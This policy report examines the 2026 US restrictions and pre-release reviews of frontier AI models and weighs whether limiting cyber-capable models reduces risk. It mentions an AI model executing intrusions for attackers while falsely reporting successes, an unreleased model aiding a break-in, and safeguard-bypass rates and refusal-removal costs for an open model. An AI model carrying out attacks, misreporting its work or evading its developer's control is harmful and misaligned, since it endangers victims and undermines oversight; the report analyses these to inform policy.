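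US export rules do not cover information or software that is "published", which broadly means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption because anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The argument's weak point is that Anthropic let the public use the model but kept the weights secret. It also never offered Mythos 5 to the public.

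A model's answers do not automatically count as published either. Just Security points out that a model writes each answer for one person, which is different from publishing it. The model may also combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published.

Under the exemption, a developer that posts its model's weights online may escape export controls, while one that keeps the weights on its own servers may still be covered, even though it can withdraw the model. The usual justification for the exemption is that controlling something everyone already has would achieve nothing.

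The exemption also reflects the First Amendment's protection of free speech and access to information. Similarly, the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind many US sanctions, to restrict "informational materials". A customer that sued over the June order argued that Fable 5 falls into this category.

The Berman Amendment argument faces an obstacle because Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such amendment. The argument would matter more if the government tried to restrict models through sanctions, which already bar the sale of some cloud services to Russia. The First Amendment applies whichever law the government uses. In a First Amendment challenge, a court would have to decide whether a working AI model is more like a book or a machine, and how much that matters when the government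 is concerned about computer attacks.

### Legion's lawsuit

The customer was Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company with employees in Canada, which sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its legal powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order.

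*Legion Legaltech v. United States* ended without a ruling on these issues. Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

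The order lasted only eighteen days, so a court had little time to rule on the main question. A future order could also end before a court rules, since a developer that depends on one model has a strong reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a judge. Kessler has told Congress that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies stay outside the review process in the president's June order. Companies have to take that warning seriously without knowing whether the courts would uphold such limits.

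### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access as well as exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order against Anthropic, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The House bill has not become law, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as before the Senate's banking committee.

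The bill's existence weakens the government's position on the June order. If the bureau could already control remote access, the House would have had little reason to give it that power. However, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the office of Senator McCormick, a supporter of the bill, says only that the 2018 law does not "explicitly" address remote access, so the government could argue that the law covers it implicitly. Courts are often reluctant to infer much from a bill that Congress has not enacted.

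The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's. The commerce secretary must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition would cover a German in Berlin who used a model on a server in Virginia and, apparently, a German in Chicago who used the same model. The government would still have to show that the model was an item subject to export law.

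The bill would do less to address how the government imposed the June order. It would require the secretary to tell certain congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, the risk they address and their likely economic effects. The regulations would not need the committees' approval. Because this requirement applies to regulations, a private letter to one company might not trigger it.

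The bureau has since found another way to limit remote use of chips, though not of models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the measure on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips need a licence under the rule if they are used in a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The licence applies to the chips, which are physical goods, so the bureau does not have to argue that the computing service is an export. A similar rule for a model would be harder to write when the developer runs the model on chips that never leave the United States.

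### China's draft controls

China has proposed export controls that distinguish more clearly between technology and access. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft list that would add 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

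The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. It does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If a bank in Singapore wanted to use a restricted Chinese model, the developer could answer the bank's requests from servers in China but would need permission to install the model on the bank's computers. Lutnick's June letter would have required a licence for both kinds of access.

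This approach protects a country's technology better than it protects other people from misuse of it. A foreign criminal could still send requests to the Chinese model, with only the developer's safeguards to stop them. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, much as the American rules exempt published material.

Some of China's proposed export bans depend on a model's training data or use rather than its capability. They would cover the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. A mediocre model could be covered because of its training data, while a model much better at hacking but trained on public code might not be. The list is still a draft, but companies have had to register some transfers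 in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

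## Government review before release and licensing

Export controls apply when a model goes abroad or a foreigner uses it. A government that also worries about domestic users, or wants to examine a model before anyone has it, needs some kind of review before release. The weakest kind only requires the developer to announce the model, while the strongest makes it illegal to release the model without a licence.

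### How much each tool compels

| Tool | Who has to prove what | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Nobody proves anything; the developer supplies facts | The release goes ahead |
| Voluntary testing | Nobody; the developer may decline the test | The release goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | The developer must show that the tests took place | The release goes ahead if an outside firm can run the tests, and stalls if only the authority can |
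| Power to block | The authority must show that the model is too dangerous | The release goes ahead |
| Licence | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The release stays illegal |

A power to block and a licence both let an authority keep a model off the market, but they have opposite results when the authority is short of staff. If developers finish five powerful models a month and the authority can examine only two, 18 models are waiting after six months. The public may already be using all 18 if the authority has only a power to block, whereas nobody can use any of them if each model needs a licence. Such a shortage is quite likely in the United States, given CAISI's small budget.

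A government request that a company is free to refuse may still work like a licence if officials can punish the refusal in some other way.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed several agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary testing framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model under the classified threshold. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early to protect critical infrastructure. A draft from May reportedly allowed 90 days of government access.

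In the White House text, those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before the public release. If a developer planned to supply its partners on 1 October and the public on 15 October, the government could have the model from 1 September. If reviewers found something alarming on 28 September, the order would give them no power to delay either release.

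The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials could still require licences under other laws, because another clause preserves the powers those laws give them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those laws, on export controls, to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic alone.

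Developers cannot hold the government to the order either, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a company's model for 60 days, the company could not sue for a breach of the 30-day limit.

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the public would get no chance to comment on the classified criteria, although federal agencies usually allow comment when they set standards. It also warned that voluntary schemes tend to become standards of care, which courts use in negligence cases to judge whether a company was reasonably careful. If nearly every developer submits its models for review, one that doesn't may look careless after an attack, even though no law requires the review. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, since they would be handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

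### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was the next company to hold back a model. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

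On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and gave it to roughly 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers. It said Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

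OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware cited a source who said the US government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. Both accounts can be true. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to think the same could happen to it.

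OpenAI complied but said the method should not "become the long-term default". In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, it argued that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the delay as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

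Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. She was right that no law governed the decision. The framework that the June order called for was still unfinished (Quartz, 2026), so there was no published standard for Sol to meet and no set date for a decision.

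The government does seem to have followed some process. AlgeriaTech, citing The Next Web, reports that CAISI staff tested Sol directly. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited launch. The delay was short compared with most government approvals, but during it the request worked much like a licence requirement, because OpenAI could not safely widen access until officials were satisfied.

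### A framework nobody has published

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not release the text, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies the next day, and companies that were not invited learned about it from the press.

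According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. "State of the art" is an odd basis for a threshold, since a model that can break into a bank's computer systems could lose that status when a rival releases a better one, yet remain just as dangerous.

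The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Open-weight releases are the only kind a developer cannot reverse, so a check beforehand would be most useful for these models. However, the most capable ones come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to send them to the NSA. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) found that some American companies working with open weights disliked being excluded, because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

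During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees goes further than the order's text, which covers only the government's access and later releases. If companies follow it, it would reduce the risk from models that developers use internally before launch. That risk became obvious in July, when OpenAI's unreleased research model helped break into Hugging Face.

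Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The good reasons for hiding the test questions don't apply to the length of the review, the confidentiality rules or how officials choose trusted partners. The White House had not published any of this as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

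It is hard to tell how well the framework works. Companies cooperate, as Google did when it gave the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon in September, but their cooperation does not show whether reviewers find problems or what happens when they do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, assess the models, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would keep the final decision.

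The administration added another voluntary scheme instead of making the review compulsory. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which provides for independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the result as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

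### What binding law requires

The European Union and California impose binding duties on AI developers, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

| Law | Main duties | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
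| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | No |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk", mainly those above the Act's threshold for training compute. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and protect it against theft. A developer that has met its other duties can release the model the day after notifying the Commission, without waiting for a reply.

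In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore block a model, but it is likely to do so mainly after release. That may be enough for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for an open-weight model.

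California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it releases the model. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a developer that truthfully reports a serious danger, and otherwise follows its own published framework, has probably complied with the law.

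New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that prohibited the release of a model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. Both state laws also face federal opposition, because an executive order of December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state regulation of AI.

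State laws in the United States are public and compulsory, but they cannot stop a release. Oddly, the federal process has already delayed one, even though it is secret and voluntary.

### Proposals to go further

In June 2026, the two leading American developers disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a model's deployment. OpenAI proposed an evaluator without that power. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two plans and notes that most of the institutions they depend on do not exist yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the president's order to require testing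 for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned against overly broad regulatory power.

By October Anthropic had turned its plan into a draft bill, which Politico obtained. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes its main terms. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine developers and their models. They would have to notify the department within 72 hours of finding that a model could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's control. To stop the release, the department would then have to persuade a federal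 judge in Washington.

The government would have to predict how much damage a model would cause, which is difficult. Testers can show that a model builds a working exploit for a browser, but the cost of an attack also depends on who uses the exploit, how many people have installed the patch and what the attacker wants. A company's lawyers could dispute each of these estimates while the model was already on sale. TechSpot mocks the bill for apparently tolerating $999 million of damage. This objection is less serious because it applies to any numerical limit, and the bill's figures are close to the ones California uses to define a catastrophic risk.

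At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves without human involvement, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test every frontier model. If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that such decisions would follow "a well-defined administrative process".

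As Stanton describes it, this is compulsory testing with a power to block. The licences are for testers, so a developer would not have to prove its model safe enough to release. The power is still broader than the one in the October draft, because it covers models that a company uses only internally.

Trahan has co-sponsored a bipartisan alternative, the FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian agency. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. However, Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto regulation. A bill would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to become law.

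### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of these proposals accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape its rules to suit themselves. Sacks, the president's adviser, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that his company tries very hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers down, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content, according to Fortune (2026).

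A licence can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. A review that costs $2 million makes little difference to OpenAI, but it would take a fifth of the budget of a start-up with $10 million. A capability threshold reduces this problem because most start-ups' models fall below it. It does not help a small company that builds an unusually capable model, which is the kind of competitor a leading company might fear.

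Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he observes that Anthropic is winning that competition, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. Anthropic's motives do not determine whether its proposals are good, though, and Amodei himself writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large companies as a complete solution.

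The same criticism applies to the existing voluntary scheme. Three leading companies commented on a secret framework that applies only to closed models, while smaller developers could not read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". A public statute would at least let competitors see the rules and challenge them.

### Lessons from drug approval

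In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which kept the deadline from running out, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

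An AI licensing authority could copy several features of the FDA's drug approval system. The FDA publishes guidance on the evidence it expects and gives its reasons when it turns an application down. The company can ask for a hearing and then go to court. The FDA also lets some seriously ill patients use a drug before approval, and a licensing authority could similarly let defenders use a model before its public release.

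Exceptions for testing need legal limits on the number and kind of users. While Frances Kelsey at the FDA was holding up the application to sell thalidomide, the manufacturer gave samples to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed testing, and the doctors passed them on to about 20,000 patients. Without such limits, an AI developer could similarly call a wide release "defensive testing."

The comparison with drug approval fails because regulators cannot get the same kind of evidence about AI models. A clinical trial measures what a drug does to the people who take it. Most of the harm from a capable model would fall on people who never used it, and no one can run a trial in which real criminals attack hospitals. Testers have to rely on simulated networks and on guesses about who will want the model. A developer also cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, so requiring such proof for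 a licence would amount to a ban.

A review like the FDA's would also be too slow. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in roughly ten months, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July 2026 and the much more capable Astra in September. Most customers would have stopped wanting Sol long before a ten-month review of it ended.

### Lessons from nuclear licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 resembles capability-based restriction more closely. It forbids anyone to operate a nuclear reactor without a licence, however well built the reactor is, and controls materials that could go into a bomb. To license a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that it will provide "adequate protection" to the public. This standard allows some risk, and it would suit AI better than a demand for proof of safety. For research reactors, the Act requires the commission to regulate as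 little as its duties allow. A law on AI could set the same rule for defensive security work.

People whose interests a reactor might affect can request a hearing, even if they have no connection to the applicant. AI policy has no equivalent so far. Legion LegalTech, which depended on Fable 5, had to sue to be heard, and hospitals that a hacker might use a model to attack had no say.

Nuclear law works partly because plutonium is scarce and inspectors can count it. A thief could copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. A reactor licence can last up to 40 years before renewal, which is far too long for a model because its abilities and the alternatives to it can change within months. A model's licence might need renewal every six months, with the licensing authority free to relax its conditions as well as tighten them.

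Reactor licensing is even slower than drug approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2025, President Trump told it to decide such applications within 18 months.

An AI licence would need a much shorter deadline, and the law would have to specify what happens if the agency misses it. Treating silence as refusal would let an understaffed agency halt the industry, while treating it as approval would leave the public dependent on a reviewer as persistent as Kelsey. One compromise would let a developer offer the model from its own servers after 30 days of silence, where the agency could still order its withdrawal, but require explicit approval before the developer could publish the weights.

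### Due process

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's interest in acting. In June 2026 Anthropic got about 90 minutes' notice and was given no specific reason that it could respond to.

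National security does not remove the right altogether. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, though it could keep the classified evidence secret. By that reasoning, an AI developer might never see the NSA's test questions, but it should learn what its model did that alarmed officials, at least as far as that information is unclassified.

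Companies have less legal protection under export law than under most regulation. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general statute that lets people challenge arbitrary agency action in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the agency's legal authority, but challenging an order merely as unreasonable is much harder. A dedicated licensing law could restore that kind of challenge.

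When an emergency leaves no time for a hearing, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side has spoken, but the order generally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days without any hearing. A licensing law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give their reasons within a few days and justify any longer suspension to a judge.

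If courts treat publishing a model as speech, the government would face still stricter rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films because a cinema owner had to go to court to overturn a ban. The justices required the censor to quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that it was unprotected. Anthropic's October draft puts a similar burden on the Commerce Department. That would protect developers well, but a judge would have to decide quickly, on technical and perhaps classified evidence, how much damage a model might do.

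## Whether restricting capability reduces the risk

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would hear evidence about how much damage a model could do. But a very dangerous model may still not be worth restricting, because attackers may have other tools and the people who repair software may need this one. The argument for restriction has four premises:

1. The capability lets people do severe harm.
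2. The restricted model adds a lot to what attackers already have.
3. The limits keep that extra ability from attackers for a useful length of time.
4. Defenders lose less from the limits than attackers do.

All four are matters of degree, but strength in one cannot make up for complete failure in another. For example, restricting access to a very dangerous model does not reduce the risk if attackers can download an equally capable one.

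### Harm from AI-assisted attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used a Claude model much weaker than Mythos Preview against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers had Claude carry out the intrusions itself, with little human oversight, whereas earlier attackers had mostly asked for advice.

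Claude also sometimes reported successes it had not had, so the attackers had to check its work, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Many attacks do not need a new flaw. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected the growth in attacks to come largely from known flaws that people had not patched. If so, the dangerous skill is turning a published flaw into an attack quickly, and models well below the frontier may be good enough at that.

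A more direct objection is that the predicted attacks have been hard to find. In late August 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

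However, Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its servers. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no record with a provider, and the victim sees the intrusion without learning which model helped. The lack of reported attacks is therefore only weak evidence of safety. If open models made serious attacks much easier, the total number of attacks should eventually rise, whatever people blame for them, but a month or so is a short time to look for an increase.

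### What Mythos added in June

Two days after the June export order, a group of security leaders wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* agreed that AI was making it far easier to find flaws and write exploits, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at both. But it said the models were "not uniquely good", and that many signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work.

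Three weeks later, the government's own centre, CAISI, published test results that allow a partial check. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program.

| Model | Who could use it in early July 2026 | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Organisations Anthropic had chosen | 57.2% | 65.6% |
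| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone with enough computing power | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The signatories were right that other models had capabilities similar to those of Mythos. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the puzzles, though the difference could be due to chance. But attackers could freely use only GLM-5.2, which scored well under half as high as Mythos Preview at building exploits. CAISI had also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so a criminal with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account would have got less help than the scores in the table suggest. An unfiltered Mythos would therefore have given most attackers considerably more capability than they had in June.

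That supports Anthropic's April decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public more than it supports the government's June order. By then, Anthropic was giving Mythos 5 only to approved partners, and Fable 5's filters blocked most attack work. The order took away whatever attackers could still get past those filters, along with everything honest users were getting.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) raised another objection, that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI agents had beaten Mythos in several tests. The objection is weaker for a criminal group with no such researchers, because it would gain the most from a model that needs little supervision.

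### How quickly open-weight models caught up

Any lead Mythos Preview had over open models in June was much smaller by September. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, after training it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company in effect staged the release, giving the model first to vetted security partners. Two weeks later it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

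In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start on attackers with similar models, "but those models have now arrived". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports their test results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In a harder test on 100 open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had managed none. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

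One researcher left GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown bugs and chained them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals altogether at about $1,200.

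Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people think a free competitor is dangerous. But Anthropic also conceded in its note that much of Mythos Preview's lead had disappeared, and other testers got similar results. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, the evaluation company that also tested Astra, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

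Z.ai's own scores show that the best models had improved in the meantime. Baptista and Chen report in a Reuters story that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An attacker in September therefore had access to a model roughly as capable as the best one in April.

A five-month lag is about what earlier measurements would have predicted. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months with GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the shorter lag might not hold for a jump in capability as large as Mythos Preview's. GLM-5.3 suggests that it did hold, at least for building exploits.

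Restriction might slow the followers a little, because developers of open models train partly on the answers of closed ones. Moussouris, the specialist who reviewed Amazon's report, accepts in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the June shutdown inconvenienced Chinese developers, but says they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. Stopping one of them wouldn't be enough, because a release by any other would end everyone's head start.

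### What a lag of five months is worth

The value of the lag depends on how quickly defenders can update or replace their systems. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to put 271 fixes into a single Firefox release, so people who update their browsers promptly got the fixes long before GLM-5.3 existed, without needing access to the model themselves. Five months is probably worth nothing to a factory that replaces its control system every ten years and never updates it in between, since it is only about 4% of the time between replacements.

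Some volunteer maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of flaws, so they needed time to write patches more than they needed another scan. A lag gives them that time only if someone has told them about the flaws and attackers haven't found the flaws independently.

Defenders can also get a new head start with each generation of models. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, approved defenders had already moved on to Mythos 5. If open models stay five months behind, defenders have five months each time to get repairs onto people's machines. If repairs typically take eight months, attackers have three months to exploit each new batch of flaws. Cutting the repair time to four months would then do more good than lengthening the lag to seven.

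However, the lag mostly holds back criminals who cannot find good flaws themselves. A large country's intelligence agency employs people who can, and it may be able to steal a model's weights or train a strong model of its own. Officials who restrict a model out of concern about foreign spies therefore probably gain less time than they would against a ransomware gang.

### Whether defenders lose less than attackers

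In her June post for Luta Security, Moussouris wrote that restricting the models harmed defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers". The security researcher Joshua Saxe takes a similar view. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he worries that criminals could manage teams of hacking agents on their own hardware, where no company can watch them or cut them off. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the June order, so for two weeks attackers could use it while defenders were without their best tool.

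Defenders can download open models too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that GLM-5.3 could help companies that want a cheap way to scan their systems, and Z.ai launched a scanning service alongside it. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that tasks both models solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. A small firm without vetted access therefore has roughly the same tools as a criminal, unless its customers or its own rules forbid Chinese models. Equal tools may still not be enough for a defender, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw left unfixed.

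Whether a restriction reduces the risk also depends on how the developer or government applies it. The June order took Mythos 5 away from the hospitals and power companies in Project Glasswing for eighteen days, and it is hard to argue that defenders lost less than attackers in that time. Vetted access works better, because it lets many defenders in and keeps most criminals out. Filters on public models are somewhere in between. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained that most organisations in need of help would never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic has since opened applications to individuals and small firms, which answers part of the complaint.

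### Encryption in the 1990s

Moussouris also cites the period when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption, and "attackers loved it". Companies generally had to limit secret keys to 40 bits in products they exported. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, which a computer could try one by one. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a key this way in about eight days, using some 120 workstations. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many values, and no computer could have searched them all.

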